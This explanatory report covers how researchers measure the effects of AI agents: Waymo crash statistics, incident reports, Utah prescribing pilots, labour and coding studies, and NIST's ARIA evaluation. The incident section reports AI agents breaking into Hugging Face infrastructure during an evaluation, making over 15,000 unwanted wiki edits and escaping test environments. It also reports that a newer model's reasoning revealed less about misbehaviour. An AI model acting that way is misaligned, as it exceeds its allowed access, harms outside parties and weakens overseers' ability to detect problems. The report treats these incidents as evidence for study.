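Driverless taxis are better documented than most other agents because a crash leaves evidence outside the operating company, such as a police report, an injured person or a dented car. Waymo, the largest US operator, also publishes how far its cars drive without a human at the wheel.

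Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published the latest peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
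|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row is the least precise because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99%.

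Waymo's own researchers produced these figures. In *Rise of the machines*, which has been submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

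Results for single cities and crash types are much less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure comes from two crashes. Its rate of crashes involving cyclists, regardless of who struck whom, was 1.19 times the human rate, but there were only three such crashes and the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Over Waymo's longer record, the rate of crashes that injured cyclists is 86% below the human rate.

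### How researchers build the human rate

The human rate is the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes divided by the miles people drove in the same places. It has to count vehicles rather than crashes because Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 instead of 3.3 as the human rate would make a fleet that drove exactly like people look about 75% more dangerous than human drivers.

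People also fail to report many crashes, while driverless taxi companies have had to report even light contact to federal regulators. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes, using an estimate from national data that 32% of them go unreported. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any underreporting of these human crashes would make its cars look worse than they are.

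Teoh and colleagues adjusted Waymo's crash count rather than the human figures. They read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Counting all 372 driverless crashes that met the study's other conditions would put Waymo's rate at about 1.8 times the human one. Teoh and colleagues kept only the 25 that people would clearly have reported and the 39 that they might have, which put the rate 68% below the human one. Counting only the 25 clear cases would put it 88% below.

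Crash rates also depend on the mix of roads. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data. They could not match the remaining streets exactly. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and dense areas tend to have more crashes. This partly explains why their estimates of the human injury crash rate in San Francisco differ so much. Waymo estimates 6.71 crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The adjustment for underreporting explains a factor of only about 1.5. Neither comparison adjusts for time of day.

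In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the Waymo car was empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. This is a benefit in that fewer people are at risk. But Teoh and colleagues point out that empty taxis could also add to traffic, in which case a lower injury rate per mile might not mean fewer injuries in a city.

The independent study only partly solves the problem of company authorship, because Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo for both the mileage and the crash descriptions. Even so, two teams that handled underreporting and road mix differently both found large reductions. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often per mile than the average human driver in these areas, an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. The size of the reduction is less certain, and these results aren't evidence about other companies' cars.

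### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be no safer than people. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently, the chance of none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is

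r ≈ 3 / n

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to demonstrate that autonomous cars are safe. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the US rate they used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

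Waymo's cars were involved in no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. The upper bound on their fatal crash rate is therefore about 6 per 100 million miles, while human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had an average of 1.1 fatal crashes over this distance and a one in three chance of none, so the absence of fatal crashes was almost no evidence that they were safer.

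Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is now close to the 275 million in the original calculation, but that formula applies only if nobody has died. After one death, the bound becomes about 4.7 / n and the required distance rises to roughly 435 million miles. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so readers cannot tell from them which formula to use. The combined category is a surrogate measure that gives an answer sooner because serious injuries are more common than deaths, but using it assumes that whatever prevents the injuries also prevents the deaths.

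### What incident reports add

Most driverless car companies don't publish their mileage, though US regulators require all of them to report crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, shows what researchers can learn from these reports without mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was also smaller. But these shares don't show whether driverless cars have fewer such crashes per mile. If a company's cars had as many turning crashes per mile as human drivers and twice as many of every other kind, turning crashes would still be a smaller share of their total.

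To compare rear-end collisions, Jang uses the number of times cars are hit from behind as a stand-in for how much they drive. When two human-driven cars collide this way, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. Among driverless cars it was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one striking car for every eight struck. This suggests that they seldom run into the car in front, but the ratio would also be lower if they braked abruptly and so got hit more often. Teoh and colleagues used mileage data to estimate that Waymo's cars were struck from behind less often per mile than human drivers, which makes that explanation less likely, although the difference could be due to chance.

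Raw counts of reports are easy to misread. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 federal records described only 977 incidents, because companies and their contractors had filed duplicates and updates. In June 2025 the regulator raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so a later fall in reports would not necessarily mean fewer crashes. The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 46% of the cases where a police agency appeared elsewhere in the report, the description did not mention the police and Jang's language model classified the crash as too minor for people to report.

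Much of what the public knows about agents that work with software has depended on what companies choose to publish. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Outside researchers then documented that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had decided not to disclose the edits because they resembled incidents it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October.

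Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. If an agent has escaped from a test environment once, its developer has reason to fix the flaw that allowed it before knowing how often this happens.

The 19 published cases do not give a rate of misbehaviour, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out. There would be one published case for about every 53,000 tasks if the agents had carried out a million, and one for about every 53 million if they had carried out a billion. The number of incidents is also unclear, since the wiki case could count as one incident or as 15,000 unwanted edits.

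The incident count is also uncertain because it omits incidents that OpenAI missed or chose not to publish. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than that of its predecessor. If published incidents fell after the release of such a model, the agents might have behaved better, or OpenAI might have caught fewer incidents.

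Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often, because the list includes only incidents described well enough to assess, and Anthropic may have published more detail.

To improve incident reports, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what they should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. OpenAI has promised a reporting framework, though Fortune notes that some safety researchers doubt a voluntary one will be enough. Reports can be incomplete even when they are mandatory. The driverless taxi company Cruise failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and US regulators responded with a consent order.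 To calculate incident rates, companies would also have to publish how many tasks their agents carry out and of what kind. Task counts would still be a rougher measure than mileage, because tasks differ far more than miles do.

### Prescribing in stages in Utah

A regulator can also make the collection of evidence a condition of release. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians check its work less closely as the number of patients grows, and the 3/n rule gives an idea of how much each stage could establish:

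| Patients | What physicians do | Upper bound on the error rate if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Review each decision afterwards | 0.6% after all 500 |
| After 500 | Check a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The first stage can reveal common mistakes before they reach anyone. Even if the agent made no errors across all 500 patients, its true rate of harmful errors could still be one in 170 patients. That rate would be unacceptable for drugs that can kill, but it may be acceptable for acne creams, where most errors are likely to be mild and reversible.

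Utah had already tried a similar arrangement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors among these 1,250 patients, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system covers about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control. With an average of fewer than seven patients per drug, physicians could easily miss a fault that affected only one drug.

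These bounds also assume that the reviewing physicians catch every error. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, many users left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about. If a patient in Utah doesn't mention an allergy and the system doesn't ask, a physician who reads the record afterwards may see a prescription that looks reasonable. To find such errors, the state would have to contact patients some weeks later and ask how the treatment went. The state would also need the same information about patients who saw a doctor to judge whether the AI prescribes as safely.

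## Population data and natural experiments on societal effects

If Utah found that its AI system prescribes acne treatments as safely as doctors do, the finding would apply only to the patients who used it. It would not show whether other patients could see a doctor sooner, or whether clinics would employ fewer people, once such services were everywhere. Those effects can't be calculated by multiplying the benefit per patient by the number of patients.

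### Why individual trials don't add up

An agent can affect people who never use it. In a hypothetical example, 200 equally qualified people apply for 100 jobs, so each has a 50% chance. A trial gives 50 of them an agent that writes excellent applications, and 70% of this group get a job. They take 35 of the jobs, which leaves 65 for the other 150 applicants, whose chance falls to 43%. The trial would measure a gain of 27 percentage points, although the number of people hired is still 100. If all 200 applicants had the agent, each would again have a 50% chance.

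A comparison between users and non-users misses any effect that both groups share. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) call this shared effect the "missing intercept" in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In their survey of Danish workers, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A trial that gave chatbots to only some teachers would miss this work, because both groups would have it.

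Researchers can measure such spillovers by randomising in two steps. They first randomly set the share of people in each area who will get the help, then randomly choose who gets it. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used this design in a 2013 study of job-search counselling in France. Young job seekers who had counselling were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of job seekers in the same areas who had none.

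Fast adoption of AI makes it hard to keep any comparison group, because even a programmer who avoids AI now works with colleagues who use it. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained software to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

Institutions also adapt to agents, so a trial of an essay-writing agent under this year's exam rules can't show what students will learn after schools switch to oral exams. Agents also change before their long-term effects can be measured. Careers take decades to unfold, and the Danish employment records end in December 2024, before the current coding agents existed.

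### Finding a comparison without a trial

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control determines who has access to the agent. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month because of an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output in Italy and in other European countries before and after the block began. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The block's suddenness makes the comparison convincing, but it was too short to show effects on careers or institutions.

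This kind of comparison is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (E_after − E_before) − (C_after − C_before)

E is the average outcome in the exposed group and C is the average in the comparison group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) make this comparison using payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The difference is −21 percentage points. In relative terms, 0.89 / 1.10 is 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones.

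The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession. To call the remainder an effect of AI, researchers have to assume that the groups would have changed by the same amount without it (the parallel trends assumption). They can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but this can't prove that they would have continued to do so.

A staggered rollout makes the assumption easier to defend. For example, a driverless taxi company might open in one city at a time. If crashes fell in each city soon after the launch there, a national change in petrol prices would be an unlikely explanation. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, from the UK government, recommends planning for staggered rollouts and suggests randomising who gets access first. A department that has to introduce a tool gradually anyway could then run a randomised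 trial at little extra cost, but the comparison would last only until everyone had the tool.

Repeated surveys can record things that no register holds, such as new tasks or an employer's policy on chatbots. Working with Statistics Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to take part in late 2023 and sent another 115,000 invitations a year later. About 25,000 people answered each time. Because the response was low, Humlum and Vestergaard randomised the reward for taking part and checked whether people who were harder to persuade gave different answers. They found no sign that non-response was distorting the results. They also changed the questions, asking about ChatGPT in the first survey and all chatbots in the second, so a simple comparison of the two would exaggerate the growth in use.

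### Coding agents at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

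To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used the fact that developers had started at different times:

1. Logs from the coding tools gave the month in which each developer first used AI.
2. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that month.
3. They subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed.

Comparing users with non-users directly would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive. With this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use, to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers in the same months. Better models and automated reviewers could have caused it, but so could any other change at the company. He and colleagues therefore estimate that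 AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. If the effect of AI grows over time, early adopters are a poor comparison for late ones, because their own output is still rising. Two methods that avoid this problem estimate average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in the simplest model, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect, because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so someone who began a big project and opened an AI tool in the same month would make the tool look more effective than it was.

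Developers probably didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. This is weaker evidence that they did more useful work, because larger changes could partly reflect AI's wordier code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a non-significant 12% in older ones, which may help explain why METR's trial on mature projects found a slowdown.

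The company also changed how it checked code. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. A trial that randomised individual developers could have missed these changes, because developers in both groups would have shared the same overworked reviewers.

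Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but only weak evidence about how hard the code will be to maintain in three years. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code from 224 organisations, human review was typically about eight percentage points less common for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

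He et al. studied a company that was keen on AI and set no spending limit. Its monthly bill for one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The researchers suggest treating the result as an upper bound for the industry.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further in a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They used confidential Microsoft records and public traces to date each developer's first use of an AI tool, then matched the developer with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because a comparison group from the same year could have included many people who were using AI privately.

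These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not applicable |

Adding across the columns gives the headline increases of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. These totals combine different people. The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so nobody was observed going through all three stages.

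Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work at each stage. Someone still has to review the code, fit it into the product and decide that it is ready. In their model, if human effort at a stage stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of material from the stage before can multiply output by at most

(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on material from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give a limit of about 1.59, so unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by no more than 59%. The model is highly simplified and these values come from one tool, so the existence of a limit matters more than its exact value. Agents that take over reviewing or releasing code would raise this limit.

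The pattern could have other explanations. AI may write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the number of lines but not the number of releases. People may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested this second explanation with two tools that don't use AI. Commits by people who subscribed to GitHub Pro soon returned to about their earlier level, while commits by people who adopted Docker, which packages software, settled about 23% above theirs. At every stage the effects were much smaller than for AI tools, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the rise.

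The release figures are the least reliable. They exclude anyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool, so a person who shipped their first program thanks to AI isn't counted. They also vary between tools, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for OpenAI's Codex, possibly because different kinds of developers chose each tool.

App store data show whether the extra software reached users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

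The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may be harder to find among so many. People also have limited time for apps, so more choice may not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better matching between apps and users is unlikely to explain the flat totals, since well-matched apps should attract at least a modest audience. But an app that someone builds for their own family or shop would count as a failure on this measure, and company software never appears in an app store.

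### Two labour-market studies that seem to disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a large gap in young people's employment, while Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours:

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
| Groups compared | More and less exposed occupations | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots, within 11 exposed occupations |
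| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Earnings and hours, plus employment at each workplace |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main result | Employment at ages 22 to 25 is 19% short in exposed jobs | Average effect on earnings and hours close to zero, with anything above 2% unlikely |

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different groups. The American study also found no widespread job loss, and experienced workers in exposed occupations did about as well as others. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of its sample, so a large fall in their employment barely moves the average. The fall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so a survey of how chatbots affect workers' pay would miss those who never got a first job.

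The Danish study did look at hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If chatbots were directly replacing young staff, the decline should have been greater where employers encouraged their use.

One explanation is that something other than AI caused the decline in both countries. Another is that AI affected all employers alike. For example, a manager who expects AI to do junior work next year may stop hiring now, even if the company hasn't bought any AI. The American comparison between occupations would detect this effect, but the Danish comparison between workplaces would miss it.

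Humlum and Vestergaard give reasons to think such spillovers were small. The 11 occupations kept a steady share of about 20% of the country's hours and earnings, and nearly all workers who did not use chatbots reported no effect on their own pay. This is good evidence against a large average effect on people in work, but much weaker evidence about the effect on young people still looking for a job.

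The American result has its own rival explanations:

- The pandemic disturbed the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well for young workers until mid-2020 and then fell back. By November 2022 the gap had returned to about its earlier level, and it has since moved roughly 17 points below it, so recovery from the pandemic explains only part of the fall.
- Exposed jobs employ more graduates. Allowing for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 points to 9. The right figure depends on whether education stands for some other problem, such as disrupted schooling, or for the kind of knowledge that AI replaces.
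- The payroll sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap in it was about 13 points. In a national survey it was 2 points, with an interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage.

The decline changed little after accounting for remote work or rising interest rates. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, a pattern neither factor would obviously predict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

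The different dates explain less than one might expect, because the decline was already visible in both countries by the end of 2024. They matter more for the present, because the American gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, as agents spread, and the Danish study has no data for that period.

The payroll records are good evidence that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind at the firms in the sample. The Danish study is better evidence about cause because it recorded who had adopted the tools. It found that chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but the difference existed before ChatGPT did. Repeating the Danish analysis with data from 2026 would provide better evidence about cause than another comparison of exposed occupations.

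### Small effects in large populations

An effect too small for most trials to detect can still matter to a country. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 is the value for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 is the value for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, n is about 39,200 people in each group. The Replika trial had fewer than 80 in each group.

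Suppose an agent raises loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations in a population of 100 million, where 10% of people already score above a threshold for severe loneliness. A change this small would not be noticeable in a friend. If scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average before the shift and 1.26 after it. The share of people above the threshold rises to about 10.35%, or about 350,000 more people with severe loneliness.

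The average doesn't show who is affected. An average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone became very slightly lonelier, or that 1% of people became lonelier by two standard deviations while the rest stayed the same. In the second case, if that 1% were a random cross-section, about 660,000 people would cross the threshold. They would be much easier to help, because most of the population would need no help.

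Population records can easily supply 39,200 people per group, but a large sample doesn't remove bias. With a million people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.0014 standard deviations. If heavy users were already 0.02 standard deviations lonelier at the start, the comparison would show a highly statistically significant difference that their use didn't cause. Measuring small effects therefore requires random assignment or a very good natural experiment.

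Randomising whole workplaces helps to capture spillovers, but it raises the required sample size further because colleagues resemble each other. With 50 people per workplace and a correlation of just 0.01 between colleagues, each group would need about 58,400 people. Few organisations other than governments and the largest AI companies could run such a trial.

### Who chooses the outcomes and who has the data

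The software company's chief technology officer chose merged pull requests as the measure of success. This measure captured the extra output but not the doubling of the reviewers' workload. If the reviewers had chosen the measure, the study might have started with how many changes a person could read carefully in a day.

Researchers often choose outcomes because someone already records them. Danish registers hold earnings and hours, so researchers could measure these precisely, but they learned about new tasks and extra work for non-users only by asking in the survey. The American payroll data include jobs and base salaries. They omit bonuses and graduates who weren't hired, so they can't show whether those graduates are unemployed, back at university or working for themselves, which is probably the outcome the graduates care about most.

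There is no neutral way to choose which outcomes matter. Ziems and colleagues say that no formula can decide which indirectly affected people to prioritise. They suggest asking who has little say in the design, who is most likely to be harmed, and who might benefit in unintended ways. The UK guidance recommends working with users and others affected to list possible outcomes, including unwanted ones, before the system is introduced. Listing them early lets evaluators record baselines that they can't measure later, such as how long code reviews took or how lonely people were before the agent arrived. Publishing the list would also make it harder to report only the outcomes that improved.

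The choice matters little if nobody can get the data. He and colleagues have published their analysis code, but the company's records are private, so outsiders can't check the result. Demirer and colleagues relied partly on confidential Microsoft data. Their public traces alone identified only about 24% of the people using one type of agent, and captured about 73% of what those people did with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues depend on records from ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers, according to *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). They publish regular summary figures from these records, which let others follow the trend but not test a new explanation for it.

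Denmark's statistics office could survey a chosen sample of workers through their official digital mailboxes and link their answers to their earnings without revealing who they were. Even with this public system, the researchers had to ask workers which chatbots they used and how often, because the companies that run the chatbots hold those records.

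## Combining results from different layers

A city deciding whether to buy companion robots might have evidence from a speech benchmark, a four-week trial and its own care records. These sources cover different people, use different units and may conflict, but the city has to make one decision. NIST, the US standards agency, has made one of the most detailed public attempts to combine several kinds of test, in a pilot evaluation called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI).

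### The ARIA pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. All were text chatbots. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

- In TV Spoilers, the chatbot discusses a series without revealing anything after a given episode. This stands in for guarding dangerous information, for example about biological materials.
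- In Meal Planner, it adapts recipes to diets and allergies. This stands in for systems that serve some groups of people worse than others.
- In Pathfinder, it plans a trip. This stands in for systems that state false information with confidence.

The stand-ins let ordinary people take part safely, but they weaken the conclusions, because a chatbot that withholds the ending of *Friends* may still explain how to grow a pathogen.

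Every application went through three kinds of test. For the meal planner they worked like this:

1. In model testing, an engineer ran a script of eight prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with a nut allergy.
2. In red teaming, people deliberately tried to cause failures. They might try to get a recipe containing a forbidden ingredient, or get the chatbot to withhold a harmless one.
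3. In field testing, people planned a meal to suit their own diet or tastes, chatted for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven trained annotators then answered questions about the 508 resulting dialogues. In 111 of 741 cases, they could not tell whether the application had broken its guardrail (the rule on what it may and may not tell the user). The guardrail question also combines opposite faults, since a chatbot breaks its guardrail both by revealing a spoiler and by refusing to share harmless information. A developer who sees a high score therefore has to read the dialogues to find out whether to make the chatbot more or less cautious.

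### Measurement trees

NIST combined results from different layers in a measurement tree, a set of nested scores with the raw data at the bottom and each node above summarising those below it. The evaluators choose a rule for each node, such as the mean or the maximum, and publish the whole tree so that readers can trace a high score to its source.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with four data points. One concept has the values 1 and 3, and another has 2 and 2. If every node takes the mean, both concepts score 2 and so does the top of the tree. If every node takes the maximum, the concepts score 3 and 2, and the top scores 3. The data are the same, but the difference between the concepts is visible in their scores only when the nodes take the maximum.

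For ARIA, NIST converted all annotations and questionnaire answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The risk in question is that the application doesn't do its job correctly and dependably. NIST (2025) published these scores for three of the applications:

| Node | A (trips) | B (TV) | C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: maximum of the three tests | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
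| Model testing (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| – annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| – red teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| – annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| – field testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |

The table shows how much an overall score depends on the rule used to calculate it. NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful because each has a different application and task, so the table can't show that A is safer than C.

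### How the rule changes the score

NIST took the maximum at the top of the tree, so A's overall score comes from red teaming, B's from field testing and C's from model testing. The label "validity and reliability risk" therefore refers to a different kind of evidence for each. If NIST had taken the mean, the overall scores would have been 1.99 for A, 3.38 for B and 4.16 for C. C's score would have been more than two points lower with no change in its behaviour.

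B's overall score also depends on NIST's use of the median to summarise the field testers' answers, whereas it used the mean for the other scores below the top level. B's testers gave it risk scores of 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for being inaccurate and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of these scores is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. With the mean, B's field-testing score would drop to 3.46, red teaming would become its worst result, and its overall score would be 3.55 instead of 4.29. A rating of 4 out of 7, the middle of the questionnaire's scale, would also become 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 10, so some of B's measured risk may reflect only indifference.

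One weakness of the maximum as a safety measure is that it depends partly on luck and tends to make an application look riskier the more it is tested. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 in all three tests, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the mean of the three scores will be 3, but the highest will be about 3.8, and adding more tests would push it higher.

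NIST also applied the maximum to scores that were already averages. Suppose a meal planner gives safe recipes in 19 red-team sessions and, in the twentieth, puts peanuts in a meal for someone with a peanut allergy. If each safe session scores 0 and the dangerous one scores 10, the average for red teaming is 0.5, and taking the maximum at the top of the tree can't recover the 10.

### Why application C's scores clash

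C did badly in model testing (6.30) but fairly well in field testing (2.80). Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. The users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, C may respond poorly to automated prompts sent one at a time, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals.

The published scores count against the idea that users missed the faults. Annotators also read the field-test dialogues and answered the same five questions for both kinds of test. Their average score on those questions was 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing, so the gap is almost as large without the users' opinions.

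The script gives some support to the explanation about automated prompts, because some of its lines begin with "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant" and would make little sense if sent to a chatbot on their own. Greenberg and colleagues also note that C's high scores come from small samples, so chance may account for part of the gap.

### What the ARIA scores lack

The three trees draw on 196 sessions with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, but include no estimate of uncertainty. If all 19 field testers had rated the same application, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% interval around the average would be roughly 1.2 points either way, which is more than the 0.52-point difference between A's scores for red teaming and field testing. Greenberg and colleagues accept that, until they can represent uncertainty, the trees are better for describing applications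 than for comparing them.

Some scores may reflect the method more than the applications. For superfluous information in field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, although they did different jobs and ran on different models. Only two annotators worked on this category, and they made 65 annotations in the whole pilot.

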